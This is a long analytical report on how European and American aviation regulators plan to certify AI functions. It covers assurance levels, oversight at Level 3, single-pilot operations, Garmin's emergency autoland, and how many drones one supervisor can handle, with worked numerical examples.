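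The AI level, by contrast, depends on the function's authority, and EASA told Halldale that its proposal adds safety impact as a criterion. The two can differ widely. A function that allocates gates without human approval has a lot of authority but little effect on safety. A display that only highlights a runway can mislead a crew at a critical moment, even though it has no authority.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the proposed Issue 03 always requires full safety and security assessments in addition to the ethics-based assessment, regardless of how critical the application is. The depth of the work on AI assurance, human-centred design and risk mitigation varies with the application.

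EASA's cap also limits how much a monitor can help a system gain approval. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes develop a part to a lower assurance level because an independent part protects against its failure. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow this reduction for a machine-learning component just because it is part of a larger system. Under a strict reading, a learned function would be kept out of a DAL A system even if a fully verified monitor could overrule it at any time. This limit is defensible while authorities lack experience with such monitors, but it discourages developers from pairing a complex function with a monitor, which would be the best way to contain it. EASA should revisit this limit among the first.

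An applicant can also count human oversight twice. If it rates a failure as less severe because the crew should deal with it, as Boeing did with MCAS, it also has to provide less evidence about the function. Applicants should get credit for crew oversight only in proportion to how often crews caught the failure in realistic trials.

### Why a model may not learn in service

EASA told Halldale that its proposal does not permit models to learn during operations in certified environments. Developers have to retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

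Test results describe one version of a model. If 1,000 aircraft each learned from their own flights, the fleet would soon have 1,000 untested versions. After an incident, an investigator would have to find out which version was running. A model could also learn from its users' mistakes. If a conflict tool treated every accepted recommendation as correct, it could learn to repeat a bad one that controllers had accepted on a busy day.

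Under the ban, a frozen tool cannot adapt to a changing fleet until the developer updates it. Updates need the same scrutiny, because a new version can make fewer errors overall and still introduce new ones. Suppose an old version makes 400 errors on 10,000 recorded climbs and a new one makes 250. The new version may have corrected 220 errors and introduced 70 others. If most of the 70 involve one aircraft type, controllers who had learned the old version's weak points will not expect them. The provider should therefore tell controllers what has changed and let them practise on examples.

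### When a tool needs no qualification

EASA's suggested exemption for tools with fully verified outputs follows from the central argument, because a person catches the errors regardless of how the software works. The exemption's value depends on whether the outputs are verified fully and independently.

Suppose the images of an airline's fleet contain 1,000 cracks. An inspector working alone finds 90% of them, and an AI tool finds 95%. If the two miss different cracks, three ways of working give very different results:

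- The inspector works alone and misses 100 cracks.
- The inspector examines every image before seeing the tool's marks, then compares. Together they miss 5.
- The tool selects which images the inspector sees. It misses 50 cracks, and the inspector misses 95 of the remaining 950, so 145 go unnoticed.

The last two cases use the same software. When it selects the images, the result is worse than with no tool, unless the inspector uses the time saved to look more carefully and finds at least 94.7% of the cracks in the selected images.

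Full verification would require an inspector to check every image, because the dangerous errors are in the images the tool left unmarked. Even then, an inspector who sees the tool's marks first is not independent. The radiologists whose accuracy fell sharply when the AI suggestion was wrong had also examined every image themselves. A maintenance company that wants the exemption should therefore record the inspector's findings before showing the software's marks. This removes most of the labour saving, but the software still catches most of the cracks that the company's inspectors miss.

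### Credit for a net safety benefit

Certification has traditionally examined what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for the accidents the equipment prevents. EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* (2021), a non-binding memorandum that does not mention AI, offers such credit for light aircraft. If new equipment has an evident operational benefit, EASA may lower its required development assurance level (DAL) by one level, for example from B to C. The severity of each failure and its permitted rate stay the same, but development becomes cheaper.

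The credit is available for changes to certain single-engine aeroplanes and small helicopters. The equipment must address a concern in EASA's safety review or the European safety plan, and must not give the aircraft a new capability, such as flying on instruments. EASA calls the assessment of benefits "somewhat subjective" and assigns it to a special board, which decides case by case and can refuse. EASA will not accept DAL D where a failure could be catastrophic.

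The proposed Issue 03 would offer a similar credit for AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a function that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its assurance level lowered by one. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set minimum, and an EASA board would again decide.

A lower development standard could save lives. Suppose helicopters without an assistant have 10 accidents of a certain kind per million hours. An assistant developed to the normal standard prevents 5 and causes 1, leaving 6. A cheaper one, developed one level lower, prevents 5 and causes 2, leaving 7.

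| | Share of the fleet that fits it | Accidents per million hours, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal standard | 20% | 9.2 |
| One level lower | 60% | 8.2 |
| One level lower, but few extra buyers | 25% | 9.25 |

The credit works only if the lower price persuades many more owners to fit the equipment. If it persuades only a few, the fleet ends up slightly worse off. The 2021 memorandum calls for applicants to justify the operational benefit and the credit they want, but not to forecast sales. EASA should require a sales forecast for AI functions. It should also check after a few years whether the benefit appeared, since pilots who trust the assistant may fly closer to bad weather than before.

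Even when the credit benefits the fleet as a whole, owners who would have paid for the normal standard now get equipment that causes more accidents, unless a manufacturer keeps selling the better version. Disclosing the reduced level would at least let them choose.

The credit could also weaken the cap on criticality. A function whose failure would be hazardous normally needs DAL B, which rules out machine learning, but a reduction of one level would bring it to DAL C. EASA should explicitly prohibit this. A safety benefit can justify less effort on methods that already work, but it does not make up for the lack of methods for learned functions at level B.

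### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance also begins with simple functions, but the FAA intends to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, contrast this with EASA's practice of setting objectives first. The FAA wants to use existing procedures wherever they suffice, gain experience in lower-risk operations, and approve "learned" systems before "learning" ones. It also warns against treating AI as a person and holds designers and developers accountable.

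Collins provided an early test with a tool that recommends a cruising altitude. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. The tool is at DAL D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation. Collins described the network, its training data, its operational domain and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The agreement provides a method for showing compliance but does not prove that more critical functions could pass. The tool is also unusually easy to check, because engineers can compare the network's outputs with those of the algorithm it replaces.

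EASA and the FAA are both helping to write a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If both agencies accept it, manufacturers could use one method of assurance in both places. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and its counterpart SAE International set up the drafting committee in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, limits the first issue to supervised models that do not learn in service, at DAL C or below.

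The committee then planned to publish in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot. But EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report that June, and *WG-114*, the committee's page on the EUROCAE website, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The delay matters because EASA wanted the standard in time to support its rules under the AI Act.

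The two authorities also want different things from the draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants requirements and evidence on measurable qualities, such as expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover valid inputs. The FAA is right that a careful process can still produce a bad model. But tests of the finished model cannot show that failures are very rare, so evidence about the process matters more as the system becomes more safety-critical.

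The draft also leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report with the same target date. In the meantime, a developer could satisfy every part of the standard and still deliver a conflict tool that no controller has time to check. Compliance would show that the developer had managed the model's complexity, but an authority would need other evidence that people can oversee it.

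HUCAN, a research project in the EU's SESAR air traffic programme, developed an iterative method for aligning the validation of advanced automation with its later certification. It also compared EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 with the handbook for SESAR projects and drafted guidelines for closing the gaps during research. This is useful because a team can still redesign its tool cheaply if an early simulation shows that controllers cannot follow it. The guidelines are preliminary and written for researchers, so they do not settle what an authority will accept.

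### A camera that looks for other aircraft

Daedalean's visual traffic-detection system is a good test of these limits. In visual flight, pilots avoid other aircraft largely by looking out of the window, and the system uses learned image recognition to help find them. It was the main example in a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and covered run-time monitoring and the assurance level of the neural network. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* reports that EASA used the findings to draft its first concept paper. The project was research and did not amount to product approval.

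Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers had applied to EASA to certify AI systems and that the first approvals were expected by the end of 2025. For a traffic detector, the terms of an approval matter as much as the approval itself, especially whether the pilot must keep watching for other aircraft and in what light and weather the system may be used.

Suppose a pilot alone notices 60% of conflicting aircraft in time and the system detects 90%. If their misses are independent, together they find 96%. If the pilot relaxes and notices only 30%, they still find 93%, so some over-reliance is tolerable. But if low sun reduces the system's detection rate to 20%, the relaxed pilot and the system together find only 44%, fewer than the 60% an attentive pilot notices alone. An approval should therefore exclude use in low sun, or require a clear warning to the pilot when glare makes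 the system unreliable.

### Whether authorities can check

An authority needs people who understand both machine learning and aviation, and it needs access to what the developer knows. In September 2026, EASA suggested that authorities ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they should leave to an independent assessor. It also advised them to find out where AI is already in use, including in their own work, and to form groups that combine certification, data, security, legal and human-factors skills. EASA still lists these as starting points, which suggests that many authorities have yet to build this capacity.

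Even a well-staffed authority cannot check everything. An assessor who spent ten seconds on each label in a set of 312,500 runway images would need 868 hours, or nearly 22 working weeks. Checking a random sample of 3,000 would take about a day, and if every label in it were correct, the assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was wrong overall. But if 50 images of snow-covered runways were all mislabelled, the sample would have about a 62% chance of missing all of them, and those may be the images that matter most in winter. An assessor should therefore choose some images by risk and others at random, which requires knowledge of both runways and models.

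An authority can find it harder to get information about a model than to find staff. A manufacturer may regard its training data as a trade secret, or may have bought the model from a company that will not reveal how it was trained. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the proposed Issue 03 cautiously leaves room for ready-made models, including large language models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. This is reasonable, since an authority that can examine only a model's answers should approve it only where a wrong answer does little harm.

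Authorities have depended too heavily on manufacturers before. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification plans for it independently. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI functions with confidence, so the knowledge gap between developers and authorities could be wider this time.

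The central argument applies to authorities as much as to pilots. If neither an authority nor an independent party can check a function, the authority should refuse it or approve it only for a less critical use. Cooperation between authorities reduces the workload, and Bezzecchi and colleagues want the EU and the United States to accept each other's findings on AI. That would avoid duplicated work, but one authority's mistake could then spread to the other, so each should keep enough expertise to question the other's approvals.

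### Three functions compared

The same reasoning leads to different conclusions for three of the cases in EASA's survey. The assessments in the table are judgements, and an applicant would have to support them with its own safety analysis.

| | Damage detection in maintenance images | Automatic go-around | Terminal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of complexity | Damage varies too much to define or test exhaustively | The estimate depends on many changing inputs and affects the aircraft's next movements | Each allocation restricts the choices for other flights |
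| Can people check it in use? | Yes, if an inspector examines every image first | Hardly, once the manoeuvre has begun near the ground | Clashes at once, favouritism only over months |
| Harm from an uncaught error | A crack in a critical part stays in service | An unnecessary manoeuvre at low height, or an unsafe landing | Delay and unfair treatment of airlines |
| Best way to reduce the risk | Independent verification of every image | A simple trigger near the ground, with the learned estimate shown earlier | Written limits, regular audits and a right to correct |
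| Suitable authority | Advice | Advice from the learned part, action only from the simple part | Automatic allocation within limits |

Damage detection can use a very complex model because the inspector's answer does not depend on it. If the company later wants the tool to select images, the company would need a different approval and would have to show how many cracks the inspector and the tool find together. A missed crack in a critical part could put the tool above EASA's cap.

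For the go-around, the best solution is to split the function. The crew would see the learned model's estimate early in the approach, but below a set height only a breach of fixed limits on speed, descent rate or runway alignment would trigger the manoeuvre. Engineers can test those limits fully, and pilots can know them in advance. The aircraft would lose some of the model's ability to predict problems, and the fixed limits will sometimes trigger a go-around that a good pilot would not have chosen, but these drawbacks are usually acceptable.

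An AI that allocates terminals can have more authority than either, because its mistakes rarely threaten safety. Conventional software can reject any plan that puts two aircraft at one gate or a large aircraft at a small one. Fairness has to be checked over many allocations. If an airline operates 20% of the flights but receives 17% of the gates next to the terminal, it gets one or two fewer than its share over 50 allocations, which could easily be chance. Over 5,000 allocations, it gets 150 fewer, and the airport should have to explain the difference or correct it. A person approving each plan would never see this pattern, so the airport gains more from publishing the figures every season than from requiring that approval.

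## AI functions that run without a person watching

At EASA's Level 3, an AI function decides and acts by itself, and the person who would normally supervise it is elsewhere or not involved. Either someone must supervise it remotely, with enough information, time, authority and skill to step in, or something other than a person must check it.

### Two substitutes for a person on the spot

EASA has changed how it distinguishes Level 3A from Level 3B. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), a person could override the function's decisions at 3A but not at 3B. EASA's example of 3B was a function that keeps an operation safe after human oversight has been lost. The proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper instead bases the distinction on whether a person is watching from a distance (3A) or not involved at all (3B).

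EASA's announcement of the draft mentions end users who are "remotely present" or absent, but does not explain who or what supervises the function in their place. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a secondary summary, does explain this, but it covers only the foreword and introduction of the 239-page draft, and the technical chapters may add conditions.

According to that summary, EASA offers two substitutes. Under *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system sends an alert. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

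Under remote oversight, a supervisor can only deal with errors that trigger an alert. Suppose an AI function makes 1,000 dangerous errors over the life of a fleet. The system detects 900 and alerts the supervisor, who deals with 95% of those in time. That leaves 145 errors, of which 100 never reached the supervisor. Better training or more staff could prevent at most the other 45. A function that assigns high confidence to a wrong output will not raise an alert about it, so the alert should come from an independent source. Remote oversight then needs much of the same equipment as delegated oversight.

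A remote supervisor also has to learn the weather, the fuel level and the nearest airports after the alarm sounds, whereas a pilot who has watched the flight for an hour already knows them.

### Whether delegated oversight is human oversight

There is a reasonable case for accepting a machine as the overseer. Article 14 allows oversight measures to match the system's autonomy and context, and lets the provider build some of them into the system. People are also poor at watching reliable automation, whereas an oversight system can monitor it without lapses in attention and react in a fraction of a second. People still decide what the oversight system checks, test it before approval and answer for its failures. In aviation, the Commission only has to take Article 14 into account, so EASA has some freedom to adapt it.

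However, Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system, and it lists abilities that belong to a person. One is awareness of the tendency to trust a computer too much, which would make no sense as a requirement for an automated oversight system. The built-in measures are there to help a person oversee the function, not to replace that person.

Emulating a watchful human also poses a practical problem. Designers can reproduce the checks they know people make, but a person is most useful when something happens that the designers did not foresee. An oversight system trained on records of human supervisors is another AI function that somebody has to oversee. If developers write the system as fixed rules instead, it is a run-time monitor, which may be an excellent safeguard but covers only the dangers they anticipated.

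Delegated oversight is therefore better described as a technical safeguard than as human oversight. It may protect people better than a tired supervisor would, and an authority could approve it for that reason. But an applicant who counts it as human oversight will be claiming credit in the safety case for a judgement that no person made.

A person can still oversee the operation as a whole without watching each flight. Suppose a manager reviews a drone fleet's near misses every evening and can ground the fleet. The review comes too late to save a drone that is about to hit a crane, but it lets the manager stop the other 50 from repeating the mistake the next day. For Level 3B, this seems the most defensible way to keep some human oversight, provided the independent safeguard is good enough to handle a hazard the first time it appears.

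Responsibility for decisions made under advanced automation remains unsettled. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible, but it does not propose an answer.

### One pilot awake in the cockpit

The best evidence on removing a human monitor comes from airliners. Manufacturers approached EASA with a plan for *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. They wanted to need fewer pilots on long flights, and argued that cockpits are already automated enough to allow this with some new systems and procedures. A later step, *single-pilot operations*, would have one pilot fly alone from departure to arrival. Neither plan depends on machine learning, but EASA's roadmap gives AI assistance for such pilots as an example of Level 2.

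EASA commissioned a study from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines literature reviews, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows waking. The other, described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), used an A350 simulator to assess workload, situational awareness and decision-making during normal flight and equipment failures. The resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and take a briefing.

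The researchers compared the lone pilot with a normal crew, task by task:

| What a second pilot does | Possible substitute | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is ill, after about 90 seconds on average in one simulation | Sensors, or regular visits by cabin crew | No single instrument detects every form of incapacitation, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew |
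| Checks the other's decisions | Software checks, or the pilot's own | Software can check some predictable tasks but not all decisions |
| Takes over at once | Waking the resting pilot | Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes |
| Covers for a toilet break | None identified that works in every case | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, less than the 150-minute segment |

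If cabin crew look in every 15 minutes and a pilot collapses at a random moment, the average delay is seven and a half minutes, five times as long as the colleague took. Sensors would be faster, but the researchers ruled out electrodes and body thermometers because they thought pilots would not accept them. Cameras that track the eyelids are less intrusive but may be unreliable in some light or when the pilot wears sunglasses.

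In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the other experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew discovered the mistake only when the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This is a single case, but cross-checking is meant to catch this kind of error.

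Crews did handle an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise, but the experiment was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be a harder test. After one at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for roughly 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask.

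Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA accepted this conclusion for current cockpits, within the limits of the research. The manufacturers had not provided details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would support a lone pilot. The researchers therefore did not show that the plan is less safe. Manufacturers can hardly expect approval based on equipment they have not described, though they could fairly object that nobody has tested the cockpits they intend to build.

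Pilots' associations welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association said the finding "could not be clearer", FLYER reported. The international federation IFALPA was more careful, calling the outcome "not a final verdict" but a reminder that commercial convenience must not compromise safety, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

The manufacturers have not given up. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research. It also attributed the pause to strong opposition from unions such as the American Air Line Pilots Association. The unions did object, but EASA gave technical reasons for the pause and had already said that cockpits would have to change.

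Airlines may gain less than the argument implies. Rutten and colleagues expected most operating costs to stay the same, while airlines would have to pay for new systems, procedures and training. Airlines might save money if regulators let crews work longer duty periods, but the researchers found no sign that regulators planned to do so.

EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology with two pilots on board. The "Smart Cockpit" it envisions would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and detect incapacitation. Testing with two pilots first is right, because the second pilot can deal with the system's failures while engineers collect data. Airlines would soon learn how often a detector raises false alarms, but much less about missed collapses, which are rare, or about how a pilot behaves after two hours alone.

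### A landing system for when no pilot can act

Emergency autoland also replaces a pilot, yet it has met little resistance. The avionics company Garmin introduced its version in 2019 for small aircraft, many of which fly with one pilot. The Air Current traces the idea to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet's cabin lost pressure and its crew lost consciousness. The aircraft flew on for nearly four hours before it crashed, killing all six people on board.

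FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways in which the system can start:

- It senses erratic flying, stabilises the aircraft and gets no response from the pilot.
- An emergency descent begins, and the pilot does not respond after it.
- A pilot or passenger activates the system by hand.

The system then broadcasts a distress call, waits 25 seconds for controllers to move other traffic, and announces where it will land. It flies to the airport, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

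Ryan, in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, reports that Garmin confirmed the first real-world activation of Autoland, which took place in Colorado on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The system took the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it safely.

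Both pilots were conscious. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that the system engaged automatically and the pilots chose to leave it on. They were in cloud and ice over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. This account of the pilots' reasons comes from their employer, and the FAA opened an investigation.

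An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, attributes the landing to an AI system in *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025). Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system* describes a more conventional system that uses known navigation procedures, known databases and scripted messages. If that description is right, autoland follows rules that engineers wrote rather than learning or inferring them, so the landing is not evidence about the safety of learned functions.

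Garmin's autoland helps to explain what people will accept. NBAA (2021), the American business aviation association, congratulated Garmin when the system won a major aviation award. Autoland takes nobody's job and is meant for situations where the alternative is probably a crash. Developers also involved people on the ground. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* describes a full test on a Daher TBM-940 in which French air traffic services took part.

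Whether autoland makes a flight safer depends more on the alternative than on the technology. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot collapses on one flight in a million and autoland fails once in 100 attempts. In an aircraft with one pilot, autoland cuts the rate of resulting accidents from one in a million flights to one in 100 million. Suppose an airline then uses autoland to replace a second pilot who would have landed safely in all but one of 1,000 such cases. The rate with two pilots was one in a billion, so the replacement makes it ten times worse. It is therefore consistent for pilots to welcome autoland in a small aircraft but reject it as a reason to fly an airliner alone.

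The Colorado flight also exposed a weakness in designing a system on the assumption that no pilot can respond. The system broadcast "pilot incapacitation" because its script was written for that case, although the pilots were conscious, and early reports repeated the mistake. The tower controller treated the aircraft as one without a working radio, even though the pilots had made some calls. The operator described the system as "binary (all-or-nothing)", meaning the crew could not keep its help with navigation while correcting its messages. A better design would let a conscious pilot tell controllers, through the system, that a pilot is still in command.

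A good backup system can also change what people do when they don't strictly need it. A reader commenting on Ryan's article argued that the crew could have turned towards lower ground, and that the system instead kept the unpressurised aircraft at about 18,000 feet over the mountains for ten minutes. This is one person's reconstruction, and the crew had to decide under pressure. But investigators should ask whether leaving the system on was the safest choice or only the easiest to justify, because other pilots will learn from the answer.

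### One supervisor for many drones

Drone operators have a strong reason to want remote oversight, because paying one pilot for each small delivery would make many services too expensive. The number of vehicles one person can handle is called the *fan-out*. In its simplest form, it depends on how long a drone can safely be left alone (neglect time, NT) and how long each intervention takes (interaction time, IT):

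fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

If a drone needs 30 seconds of attention every 20 minutes, its neglect time is 1,170 seconds and the fan-out is 40. This assumes that the supervisor notices every problem at once and that no two drones need help at the same time.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting for the operator to the calculation. If each drone waits 30 seconds on average, the calculation becomes 1,170 ÷ 60 + 1, or about 20 drones, half the original number. In their simulations, waiting reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the system called on the operator only for exceptions, which is close to EASA's remote oversight, capacity was 36% lower than the simple model predicted.

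Experiments with people have found limits in the same range, though for different tasks. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to new targets. Performance and awareness were clearly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance suffers once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. The supervisor in the drone example would reach 70% with 28 drones.

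One person can supervise many more robots by commanding them as a group. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one commander in an American military exercise. The commander completed the missions, but workload estimates often crossed the threshold for overload. The figure of 100 should not be applied to deliveries over a town, because a delivery company cannot accept the loss of even the few robots that an army can accept losing on a training site.

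None of these numbers can serve as a general legal limit, and averages don't show the worst case. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones and a thunderstorm forces all of them to change course. If the supervisor spends 30 seconds on each, the last drone waits nine and a half minutes. If it has five minutes of battery left, it will come down before the supervisor gets to it. Loss of satellite navigation or a faulty software update could cause the same delay, because the drones rely on the same navigation system and software.

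An authority should therefore ask what happens when every drone needs help at once. If each can hold its position briefly and then land safely at a preselected site, one person may be able to supervise dozens. If each needs an instruction within a minute, the supervisor in the example could handle only two or three, even if the drones rarely need help on an ordinary day. An operator should also have to demonstrate that one person can supervise the proposed number of drones in a trial with simultaneous failures, including some that the system does not report.

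### When regulators expect approvals

EASA's published dates are forecasts from industry, and EASA says of the 2035 date that it is a prediction and not a formal target. They have already moved once. EASA's first AI roadmap, in February 2020, put cooperation between people and AI in 2025 to 2030, and autonomous commercial air transport from 2035. The second, in May 2023, moved both back:

| | Expected date in the 2023 roadmap |
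|---|---|
| First approvals at Levels 2 and 3A, such as single-pilot airliners or automated conflict resolution for controllers | 2035 |
| Autonomous AI, for example in commercial air transport | After 2050 |
| Draft guidance on Level 3 | 2025 |
| Final guidance on Level 3 | 2028 |

The draft guidance was delayed, and EASA did not publish the proposed Issue 03 until June 2026. EASA's September 2026 paper still presents the 2023 roadmap as its action plan and gives no new approval dates. But the forecast for single-pilot airliners now looks optimistic. Manufacturers have to develop the new cockpit systems and then gather experience with two pilots before EASA can reconsider flights with one, and less than nine years remain for all three steps. Automated conflict resolution does not depend on these steps and could arrive earlier.

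Drones may also reach the final step in EASA's roadmap before airliners do, as EASA noted that the drone industry was pushing to get there sooner. In October 2023, China's aviation authority certified the EHang EH216-S, a pilotless two-seat electric passenger aircraft that staff supervise from the ground.
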